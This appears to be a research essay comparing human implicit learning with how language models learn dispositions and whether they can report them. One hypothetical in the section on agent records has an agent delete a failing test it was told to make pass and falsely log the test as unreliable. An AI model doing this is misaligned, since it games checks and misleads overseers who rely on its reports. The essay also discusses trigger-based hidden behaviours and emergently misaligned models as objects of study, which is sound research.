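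In the old dispute about letter pairs, Perruchet and Pacteau had shown that ordinary participants can recognize the pairs they learned, which suggested that reportable knowledge explained their judgments. The patients had less of this knowledge but judged strings about as well, so it may be a by-product in ordinary participants.

Knowlton, Squire and Gluck found in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* that amnesic patients also learned normally in a task where outcomes were partly random. Each of four cues made one of two outcomes more likely. Participants guessed the outcome, then saw the answer. Patients and controls improved at the same rate, from 50% correct to about 65%.

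### One weak memory instead of two systems

Most researchers accept that such results come from separate memory systems. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* calls the division of memory one of the key principles from work with amnesic patients. But David Shanks and others have argued for decades that a single weak memory could produce the same scores.

If photographs of forty beagles are blurred, it is hard to tell whether a particular beagle is among them, but easy to see that a new beagle resembles them more than a cat does. Recognizing a studied item requires detail, while classifying a new item requires only a rough likeness to many studied ones. Damage to a single memory system used for both tasks could therefore hurt recognition much more than classification.

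Exemplar models make this idea precise. They keep every studied example in one store and judge a new item by its similarity to those examples, usually with a formula such as

s = e^(−c × d)

where s is the similarity, d is how much the two items differ, and c is the sensitivity of memory. A low c is the blur, since it makes quite different items look alike. Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki tested this account in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* by making people without amnesia wait for different lengths of time before the tests, so that their memories faded. Their results closely matched those from an earlier comparison of amnesic patients and controls on patterns of dots.

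Shanks and Annette Kinder made the same point with a simple recurrent network, which psychologists had already used to model implicit learning. *Amnesia, Memory, and the Implicit/Explicit Learning Distinction* (Ritchie, 2006) describes how they had one network both classify and recognize strings. They reproduced the patients' scores just by lowering the network's learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights.

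Ritchie objects that amnesia comes from damage in particular places, while a learning rate affects the whole network. A model can match patients' scores without matching their brain damage. This is a good objection to the network as a theory of amnesia, but it gives less support to the claim that the scores show two memory systems, because the network shows that one set of weights can produce such scores. The choice of learning rate is also open to doubt. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* points out that a rate above the best value can hurt performance on complex tasks as much as one below it, and its subtitle states that amnesic people "learn quickly".

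The two sides also disagree about how intact the patients' learning is. Shanks and St. John argued that if patients classify even slightly worse than controls, the controls' extra conscious knowledge might explain the difference. Ritchie thinks this standard is too strict and would instead compare the sizes of the losses on the two tests. By that standard the grammar results are impressive, with a gap of about two percentage points in 1996. But in *Is implicit learning spared in amnesia?*, Shelley Channon, Shanks and colleagues found a larger deficit. They used a grammar in which the letter in one position determines the letter in another, so they could test knowledge of the rules separately from familiarity with letter pairs. Neither group learned the rules. Both favored strings made of familiar pairs, but the patients did so significantly less.

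The patients may also have better explicit knowledge than they appear to. *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008) examined a task like the one with four cues and also found that patients learned just as controls did, but it found that they had good explicit knowledge of how the task worked. A test that misses some of what people can report can make one memory system look like two, as Shanks and St. John had warned.

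According to *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, single-memory accounts can explain recognition that is worse than classification, but it is harder for them to explain recognition at chance alongside successful classification. One possible explanation is that people learn the category during the test. Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery found in 1999 that students could sort dot patterns well above chance without having studied any.

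Patients with opposite losses are the most serious difficulty for the single-memory account. Seeing a word makes it easier to identify later when it flashes up briefly. H.M. kept this benefit but recognized studied words poorly, while L.H., a patient with damage at the back of the brain, lost the benefit. Curtis tried to reproduce results of this kind with a single-memory model and with healthy people who had too little time to study. Both attempts reproduced the split between classification and recognition, as well as H.M.'s pattern, but not L.H.'s opposite pattern. Two further tests, on completing words from their first letters, mostly failed.

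Axel Cleeremans avoids a sharp division by treating the quality of knowledge as a matter of degree. On his view, weak or unstable knowledge can sway a choice between two answers but be too weak to support a description. A person can then act on something they cannot report, even though acting and reporting draw on the same store.

The brain probably has more than one memory system, given patients like H.M. and L.H. But the grammar experiments, which are the closest to fine-tuning, could on their own be explained by one. If Shanks or Cleeremans is right about these experiments, people fail to describe what they learned because the knowledge is weak or the question is poor. Either could be true of a language model, so its lack of a second memory system would be a smaller difference from people than it seems.

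### Weights and context

Training changes a model's weights by small steps. For each weight w, the basic step is

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the error on the current examples, ∂L/∂w is how much that error would grow if w increased slightly, and η is the learning rate. The same step applies whether the example is a sentence about the capital of France or a choice between $50 and a coin flip. In people, damage to the hippocampus can block most new facts and spare new habits. A model has no separate store for each and no separate way of learning them, even if some of its units come to specialize.

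The step also leaves no record of the example that caused it. Its small change is added to the same weights as the changes from thousands of other examples. A model can sometimes recite a passage from its training data word for word, but that is different from remembering an occasion of learning it, just as a person can recite a nursery rhyme without remembering the first time they heard it.

The context holds the exact text, which the model can quote, compare and count. Human episodic memory is less exact, because the brain rebuilds an event from a cue and fills in parts of it. A new conversation normally starts without the previous one's context.

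Calling one of these stores "implicit" and the other "explicit" explains little, because researchers use the words in incompatible ways. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the intermediate results that a model keeps while reading its context as implicit memory, because the model has no separate controls for writing to them or looking things up. The survey leaves the ordinary weights out of its classification, but other researchers, discussed below, call the weights implicit.

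### The same rule in the context and in the weights

The difference between the stores is easiest to see with a single rule. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, use an invented operator defined as

a Ω b = 2a + b²

Suppose one model reads three examples in its context: 3 Ω 4 = 22, 1 Ω 5 = 27 and 2 Ω 3 = 13. Another model has been fine-tuned on a thousand such examples and answers in a fresh context. Neither model has seen the formula.

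| Question | Examples in the context | Examples trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is 6 Ω 2? | The model can work out a rule and answer 16 | The model can answer 16 directly |
| What is the rule? | It can check each guess against the examples | It has no examples to check against |
| Which examples did you learn from? | It can quote them | It can only guess |
| Was one of them a misprint? | It can find the one that does not fit | The misprint has blended in with the rest |

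The fine-tuned model may still be able to state the rule. Training might have produced activations that represent "double the first number and add the square of the second", and the model might be able to put these into words. It could also write out new cases. If it answers that 5 Ω 0 is 10 and 0 Ω 3 is 9, those answers are now in its context, and it can infer the formula from them as an outsider could.

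A model can fail to use text that is available to it. Qin and colleagues tested this with 300 short exercises. In one group, a model read a rule and one to three examples, went through 10 to 15 turns of misleading conversation, and then was given a problem that required the rule but did not mention it. Only its first attempt counted. Other exercises tested whether a model would avoid a tool that had failed earlier, or whether a vivid passage would affect its later writing. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3%, and GPT-5 scored 63.0%. Models did better when they had to adopt a new preference (75.0%) than when they had to hold back a usual action (17.6%).

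Qin and colleagues present this as a test of implicit memory because nothing tells the model to recall the rule. But they did no fine-tuning, and the rule stays in the context throughout. Failure therefore means that the model did not apply an instruction it could still read, and a model that succeeds may have reread the rule. The benchmark measures whether models use information in their context without being told to, which is useful to know about an assistant. It does not show whether they can learn a regularity that they cannot state.

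### What a model can do with knowledge in its weights

Models can have trouble using knowledge stored in their weights. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described one such failure, which they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could then complete facts in the order they had learned them, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

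Next-word prediction may explain this. If the name always comes first in the training text, the model learns to predict the music from the name, but not the reverse. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the context instead, models could easily reverse it.

The percentages describe models from 2023 and are now out of date. Later work showed that the curse is not a fixed limit. Olga Golovneva and colleagues reduced it in 2024 by also training models on text in reverse order. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning generalized better when a model read the training documents in its context, wrote down what followed from them, and was trained on those inferences as well. A model that can reason in writing can also get around the problem by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's parents. These remedies all give the model the missing direction in another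 form, so they fit the original explanation.

Lampinen and colleagues give a wider account in another 2025 paper, on latent learning. The term comes from early 20th-century studies in which rats explored a maze without reward, then found their way quickly once it contained food, so they had learned the layout before it was useful. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks are poor at this. Training stores what helps with the present task, and often leaves the network unable to use other information in the same examples. The reversal curse is one case. In another, an artificial agent learned to reach certain objects in a maze and passed others on the way, but had trouble when the researchers made those others its goal.

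The researchers propose something like episodic memory as a remedy. When they retrieved relevant past examples and put them back in the network's context, the network could use them more flexibly and did better on many of the tests. Retrieval helped only after the networks had practice using information within a single context. The researchers made sure that the retrieved material included something relevant, so the experiments show how much a relevant record helps, but not whether a model could find one by itself.

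A learned disposition looks like a typical piece of latent information. Each training example shows a gamble and a choice, and the model needs only to predict the choice. The examples together imply "I am risk-seeking," but training doesn't reward the model for saying so. On the latent-learning account, a fine-tuned model should therefore do badly at answering questions about its attitude to risk.

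Models can sometimes describe their learned dispositions despite the reversal curse. Betley and colleagues' models described themselves as risk-seeking, and Plunkett and colleagues' models reported randomly assigned preferences moderately well before any training in self-report. One reason may be that a disposition is broader than a fact about one composer. A general push towards risk can affect both choices and self-descriptions, as in the experiments by Bozoukov and colleagues, while learning who wrote *Abyssal Melodies* doesn't require any other change in the model. The reversal curse is therefore a reason to expect gaps in self-report, especially about details, but we can't use it to predict where all of them will be.

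### Is training a kind of implicit memory?

The most direct statement of the analogy between model training and implicit learning comes from a computer scientist, Sangjun Park. Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that a language model is in effect a very large implicit memory, and that it will need an artificial counterpart of the hippocampus to reach human-level intelligence. The argument rests on four similarities to the way the striatum and nearby structures learn habits:

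- Learning is gradual and takes many examples.
- Each item involves a large share of the network, while the hippocampus uses a few cells for each memory to keep memories apart.
- Errors drive the changes. In habit learning the error is the difference between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets.
- A familiar input triggers a response directly, without bringing back an earlier episode.

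Park compares a model that works out 17 × 6 to a person using an abacus, who can get 102 by following rules for moving beads without understanding numbers.

The similarities are real, but they concern how a model learns and don't settle how it can use what it has learned. People usually cannot state their habits, whereas models routinely state facts stored in their weights. Park considers a rival theory that explains this better, in which the brain has a fast learner, the hippocampus, and a slow one, the cortex, which gradually builds up general knowledge. A language model would then resemble the cortex, and learning slowly would not prevent it from stating what it had learned. Park rejects the comparison because models that apply a piece of knowledge in one problem can fail in a closely related one, so they lack the flexible knowledge that semantic memory provides. The reversal curse is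 one such failure. But models can still name the capital of France in many different contexts, an ability that habits do not provide.

Some people also learn facts without remembering episodes. Ritchie describes a study by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues of three people whose hippocampus was damaged very early in life. They could not remember their daily experiences, yet they did reasonably well at school and learned a great deal of general knowledge. Their brains may have compensated because they were so young. Other patients lose both abilities, including H.M., who showed no knowledge of words that entered the language after his operation. Still, these three cases are a better human comparison for a model than H.M., and they count against the prediction that knowledge cannot be stated without stored episodes.

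Park attributes models' success to two advantages over human implicit learning. Models train on more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and their training calculates a separate correction for every connection, which a brain cannot do. If these advantages let models do things that human implicit memory cannot, then the limits of human implicit memory are a poor guide to the limits of models. Park nonetheless expects high-level logical problems to be nearly impossible for statistical learning alone, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that models now do.

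The position is also easier to support than to refute. Park counts a failure on a closely related problem as evidence that a model lacks explicit memory, but does not count a later success as evidence against this, because developers may have added similar problems to the training data. Park suggests a fairer test, in which researchers would train a model without any multiplication exercises, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it could multiply. Researchers could test self-report in a similar way by removing descriptions of risk-taking from the training data, defining the term in the prompt, and asking a model fine-tuned on gambles whether the term describes it.

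Park's point about the sources of knowledge is stronger. People can often say how they know something, or at least notice that they cannot remember. A model has no such record of where it learned something in training. If it says that it is cautious, the statement may reflect a disposition from fine-tuning, or it may repeat what the model read about AI assistants. The same weights produce both kinds of statement, in equally confident prose.

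### Agents that keep records

Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks in steps and can save notes or logs to read later. These records are a partial substitute for episodic memory. An agent that deleted a test file on Tuesday can read its log on Thursday and correctly report the deletion, even though its weights have not changed.

Unlike a person's memory, this kind of memory consists of ordinary text. Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside model used a model's behavioral record as effectively as the model itself did. The record can make an agent's reports about its past actions much more accurate without giving the agent any privileged access.

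Records are also not enough to change what a model does. Qin and colleagues tested several agents with added memory on their benchmark and found no consistent improvement. An agent that has stored the fact that a tool failed may still need a reminder to avoid it next time.

Zhoubian and colleagues describe newer designs that adjust some of a model's parameters while people are using it. Such a model could take in an experience immediately, as the hippocampus does. But unless it also stored the experience in a form it could look up, it would acquire new habits during use and have no record of where they came from.

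Written notes carry a risk that weights do not. Suppose the agent wrote on Tuesday that it had deleted the test because the test was unreliable, when the test was actually failing and the agent had been told to make all tests pass. On Thursday the agent will read this false self-report as evidence and may repeat it with more confidence. A log written automatically by the surrounding software avoids this error, but it records only the instructions and the deletion and doesn't show whether one led to the other.

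## Do other findings about human implicit learning hold in models?

Four of the predictions drawn from studies of people do not depend on any single difference between a brain and a language model. They are that learners perform better than their reports would suggest, that practice improves their performance but not their reports, that simple rules are easier to state, and that implicit learning depends little on general ability. Each now has some direct evidence from models, though the tests vary widely in how closely they match the human experiments.

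### Leaving out the garlic

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, a new habit of writing recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Agarwal then asked the model about the habit in several ways.

Agarwal used two training methods, and neither told the model about the ban. In the first, the original model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, a program swapped each banned ingredient for a substitute (asafoetida for garlic, for example), and the model trained on the edited recipes. In the second, the model wrote eight recipes for the same dish, and each one earned a reward:

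r = number of banned ingredients left out / 5

Training then made a recipe more likely if its reward was above the average for its group of eight, and less likely if it was below. The table shows results for 100 new dishes, averaged over three training runs for each method.

| Question about a dish | What counts | Untrained | Edited recipes | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use? | Answers that leave out all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
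| What would a professional chef use? | Answers that include at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| What would a traditional chef use that you would avoid? | Banned ingredients named, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which would you not use? | Answers that name at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The trained models nearly always avoided the five ingredients but could name almost none of them, which looks like an extreme case of performance exceeding what the learner can report. The drop from 0.48 means less than it seems to, because the untrained model had no ban to report and its score reflects what it happened to say about cooking, not any knowledge of itself.

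When asked about a professional chef, the trained models often left the banned ingredients out of that person's cooking too. Agarwal concludes that they had learned to suppress certain words in any context rather than a rule about their own cooking. This may explain the failure, because a model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble including it in a list of things it avoids.

The request for a list is therefore a poor test by Shanks and St. John's information criterion. It is about a personal rule, but the model may have learned something about words, and the model can answer only with the words that training suppressed. A question that supplied the word, such as "Do you cook with garlic?", would avoid the second problem, but Agarwal did not ask one.

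Agarwal also tried another form of question, asking a model what it would personally use in a dish. The model predicted whether each of the five ingredients would appear in its recipe with 87.8% accuracy. A probe, a small classifier trained to read the model's activations, reached 83.8% at best. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient gave 77.4%. Agarwal infers that the model can access the relevant information and fails only when asked to list its constraints.

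The form of the question clearly changes the result, but the 87.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. The question behind it is almost the same as the one that measured compliance, so the model was in effect making the same choice twice, once as a list and once as a recipe. The figures also do not seem to come from a trained model. Recipes in this part of the study left out garlic only 19% of the time, but a model that omits all five ingredients from 90% of its recipes must omit garlic from at least 90%. Agarwal does not say which model produced these recipes, but the untrained one fits better. If it was the untrained model, the result shows that a model can predict what its recipes ordinarily contain, but not whether it can report a ban it has learned.

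Agarwal also tried to restore reporting by adding to the edited recipes 20 examples of the model answering questions about itself by naming all five ingredients. The average number of ingredients it named as avoided stayed at 0.16. The examples raised the share of answers naming at least one ingredient from 19% to 43% when the prompt mentioned the training, but compliance fell from 90% to 78%. Another attempt rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients when speaking for itself and for including them when describing a chef, but the model ended up including them almost everywhere.

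The study used one small model, five ingredients and a single wording for each question. It is good evidence that training can produce a habit without a usable description of it, but weak evidence of how common this is, because a ban on words may be unusually hard to describe.

### Does report come with practice?

In the sugar-factory task, practice improved people's control of the factory but not their answers to questions about it. In the closest test on models, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment in which a model learns a character's random preferences from choices alone. They used open models, which they could examine at many points during training, and never trained them to report.

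After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was meant to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned most of the behavior early and could describe it accurately only much later, without being trained to do so.

The reports had been more accurate before training. In all but the smallest model, they had matched the model's choices better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both. Training on random preferences then changed the choices, but the reports didn't change with them at first. In the smaller models, the reports never came to match the new choices. In those with 4 and 8 billion weights, reports and choices ended up negatively correlated, so the reports tended to contradict the choices.

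Atkinson and colleagues think the delay depends on where in the network the preferences are. When they removed the adapter from one layer after another, the later version of Qwen3-32B lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first version. They then took a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40. Its reports became much more accurate. Training only the later layers produced reports that were useless or worse.

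They also trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, building one of each pair on the early version of Qwen3-32B and the other on the late version. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. Layer 38 of 64 mattered most for the reports in both groups. It also mattered most for the choices in the accurate models, but layer 49 mattered most for the choices in the inaccurate ones. A process at layer 38 can't use information that first appears at layer 49. No one has yet explained why the preferences move to earlier layers during training.

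Not every model showed the delay. In Google's Gemma-4 models, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor. Qwen3-32B's early slump also disappeared when it could reason in writing before answering. That may not mean it could describe what it had learned, because it also reasoned before choosing, and common sense may again have shaped both its choices and its reports.

Report can also arrive at about the same time as the behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a model to answer in French whenever a rare string appeared in the prompt. They saved five versions along the way and measured the habit as

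m = average French score with the string − average French score without it

where the score runs from 0 to 1. They then trained a separate reporting adapter for each version and asked it 100 general questions about the model's behavior, five times each. While m was 0.26 or lower, at most 8% of the questions drew a correct description in any of the five answers. Once m reached 0.70, more than half did. The adapters had material from the same training data in every case, so they were not simply repeating it. But this is one habit at five points in time, and it shows when a report becomes possible with help, not when a model would give one unaided.

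Later training can change how a model describes itself. According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that became broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after further training corrected the behavior. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in models trained on code.

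The sugar-factory prediction therefore fails for some models and holds for others. Qwen3-32B resembles the participants in Sanderson's transport task, whose accounts took a long time to become accurate, more than people whose accounts never improve. If Atkinson and colleagues had stopped at step 1,000, they would have found the classic dissociation. Studies of people that last an hour or two may also stop too early to see accounts become accurate.

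If models resemble people whose skills have become automatic, a disposition that a model can describe might become harder to describe with very long practice. No study seems to have tested this adequately. The negative scores of the smaller Qwen models are suggestive, but those models had never reported the new preferences well. A proper test would start with a disposition that a model describes correctly after brief training, such as favoring risk, and continue training long after the model's choices had stopped improving. Researchers would ask the same questions in a fresh context at every stage. They would also need to train a second copy of the model for just as long on gambles with random answers, because any long training on one-letter answers might damage a model's ability to describe anything.

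### Simple rules and complicated ones

Hayes and Broadbent's participants described a rule well only when it depended on their latest entry. Berry and Broadbent (1988), in *Interactive tasks and the implicit–explicit distinction*, likewise concluded that the salience of the link between a decision and its result matters a great deal. In one of their tasks, which *Synthetic grammar learning* describes, people learned to reach a target number of passengers by setting the interval between buses, but could not state how the two were related.

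A model that can apply a simple rule can't always state it. In an early study, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) created a set of tasks called ArticulateRules. A model is given strings of five words, each labeled true or false by a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and has to label a new string. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 was more than 90% accurate on ten types of rule, including on strings altered to reveal whether it was using a slightly different rule. When asked to state the rule, it failed in all 200 cases. Even after training on correct explanations of other rules, it still scored zero on seven of the ten types. It did better at choosing between two descriptions of the rule, and training raised its accuracy on that task above chance for nine of the ten types.

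Those results are dated, because GPT-3 is from 2020 and was poor at following instructions. We also can't learn much about complexity from them, because all the rules were simple. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) provide a better comparison in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They gave GPT-4 sets of objects, told it which ones were "wudsy", and asked it to state the rule and label more objects. Some rules concerned only the object itself, such as "blue or small", and others were relational, such as "the only blue object in the set".

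| | Rules about the object itself | Relational rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy late in the task | 93% | 69% |
| People's accuracy late in the task | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4's labels that fit its own stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Final stated rules equivalent to the true rule | 44.1% | 0% |

GPT-4 reported none of the relational rules correctly when judged against the experimenters' rules, but its reports were almost perfect when judged against its own labels. For "the only blue object in the set", it gave a rule about small blue rectangles and triangles, which was wrong but fitted 82% of the labels it had seen. A rule's complexity affected what GPT-4 learned much more than whether it could state the rule it was using. Judging its reports against the experimenters' rules repeats the mistake with the plural nouns, which only the third row of the table avoids.

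Even the third row needs care, because GPT-4 had to write its rule before labeling the objects. It may have been following a rule it had just made up rather than describing one that already guided it. There is also no human figure to compare it with. An earlier team asked people for their rules in the same task, but found the descriptions much vaguer than the rules people seemed to be using, and did not analyze them.

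A newer test separates doing from stating. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, had six models play a text game in which, for example, a guardian's class decides what size of weapon will defeat it and the guardian's role decides the color. The models read accounts of earlier quests, from which they could work out the rule, and then had to act on it. Their score combined the success rate with a measure of efficiency:

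efficiency = (n / t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts needed to try every possibility, and t is the number the player needed to succeed. With nine possibilities, success on the first attempt scores 1, success on the third scores 0.25 and success on the ninth scores 0.

Performance correlated with the ability to state the rule at 0.54 across models and tasks, and at 0.85 for people, although only seven people took part. People who missed the rule generally could not play efficiently, while some models played fairly well with almost no ability to state it. In this game, then, the dissociation between performance and stated knowledge that psychologists expect in people appeared in the models but mostly not in the people.

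Zheng and colleagues found that copying explains part of this. In one task, the models' scores rose and fell with the chance of succeeding by copying a weapon from the earlier accounts, even when those accounts did not contain enough information to work out the rule. Asking about the rule would not reveal this copying, just as it would not reveal the use of letter pairs in Reber's experiments.

In all these experiments, the examples were in the context. For dispositions in the weights, the evidence on complexity is indirect. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter, which is about as simple as a disposition gets, was enough to make a model describe itself as risk-seeking. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite work by Wang and colleagues showing that models describe themselves much less well when a behavior appears only after a narrow trigger. A conditional habit is more complicated than an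 unconditional one, but it also appears less often, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

Hayes and Broadbent's design would make a better test. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to respond according to the user's latest message and another according to the message before it, using the same messages and responses for both. They would train both copies to equal accuracy, infer from each copy's responses which rule it actually followed, and ask it about that rule in a fresh context. They would pair messages with responses at random so that they wouldn't mistake a good guess for self-knowledge. If the second copy's reports were worse despite equally good behavior, the human result would hold in models.

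### Artificial languages for GPT-4o and o3-mini

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) stayed closer to the human experiments by adapting three of them for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering. After each task, the researchers asked the models what patterns they had noticed.

The first language had nine invented nouns, some with the regular plural ending "-ka" and the rest with endings of their own. The models then had to form plurals of new nouns. The table shows how often they chose "-ka", along with results from the original study.

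| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| Children | 92% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% |

Like the adults, o3-mini used "-ka" about as often as it had appeared in the examples. It correctly named the ending in 17 of 30 runs. GPT-4o used the ending much less and never identified it. The models' ability to report the ending roughly matched their performance in using it, and there was no sign of a skill that they could not describe.

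In the second language, certain marker words had to go with certain groups of words. People gradually got better at rejecting sentences that broke this rule, at least when the markers were frequent. Neither model improved, and o3-mini rejected almost every sentence, including the correct ones. In many runs, o3-mini explained that it had accepted only sentences matching the examples, which fits its behavior. But when asked to correct faulty sentences, it nearly always succeeded by consulting the examples. It had access to information that it did not use in its judgments, which is the reverse of what Reber found.

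The third experiment was the most like Reber's and used letter strings from an easy grammar and a harder one. Both models improved with feedback and did better on the easy grammar. Like people, they also answered questions about the easy grammar better than questions about the harder one. This supports the prediction about simple rules, although people chose from a list of answers and the models had to write their own.

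In these experiments, the models learned in context and could reread every example while answering, whereas Reber's participants had to rely on memory. There is also little reason to call the learning implicit in a reasoning model such as o3-mini, since it can form and test hypotheses before each answer. A closer copy of Reber's experiment would fine-tune a model on grammatical strings without mentioning rules, then ask it in a fresh context to judge strings and describe the rules. Researchers would also need to ask the model about letter pairs, and a second model trained only on the pairs would show how much of the first model's judgments the pairs explain.

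### Does a more capable model learn or report better?

According to *Influence of Emotions on Elementary-School Children's Implicit Learning*, Reber proposed that implicit learning does not depend on age and varies little between people. He made a similar claim about IQ. Later work supports these claims only under certain conditions. *How Explicit and Implicit Test Instructions in an Implicit Learning Task Affect Performance* concludes that age makes no difference as long as explicit knowledge cannot influence the test and the test does not depend on complex units. *Selecting for Learning Potential* describes experiments in which scores on a learning task correlated with cognitive ability when the task was explicit, but only weakly or not at all when it was implicit.

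If models resemble humans in this, greater ability should help them describe a simple disposition more than it helps them learn one. Atkinson and colleagues found this pattern in the Qwen3 family. Models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights all eventually made choices that correlated at about 0.9 with the intended preferences, but only the largest began to report them. Introspection adapters also worked better in larger models.

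Sherburn and colleagues saw a similar pattern in older OpenAI models, which learned from examples in their context. The models appear in order of capability.

| Model | Labeled new strings correctly | Stated the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 96% | 0% |
| Babbage | 92% | 0% |
| Curie | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72% |

The middle column makes the weaker models look better than they are, because the researchers used the three types of rule that each model handled best. Perruchet's warning about easy tasks applies here. On the harder "wudsy" task, Loo and colleagues found that a Gemma model with 2 billion weights labeled 81% of objects correctly late in learning when the rule concerned only the object itself, while one with 7 billion got 97%. More able models therefore learn better when the rules are harder, at least when they have to work out the rules from their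 context.

Accurate reports don't strictly require a large model either. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reported its preferences much more accurately when training changed only its early layers, and the small GPT-4o-mini did almost as well as GPT-4o in the original version of that experiment. A larger model may be more likely to store a preference where it can use it in its reports, without being any better at introspection in general.

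No study yet compares models across a wide range of ability on learned dispositions of varying difficulty. Researchers could build one from the same choice task by giving the characters two, five or ten preferences. They would record how many examples each model needed to reach the same accuracy, and only then compare the models' reports. They would also need to include models of similar size but different ability, because existing comparisons within one model family cannot separate size from ability.
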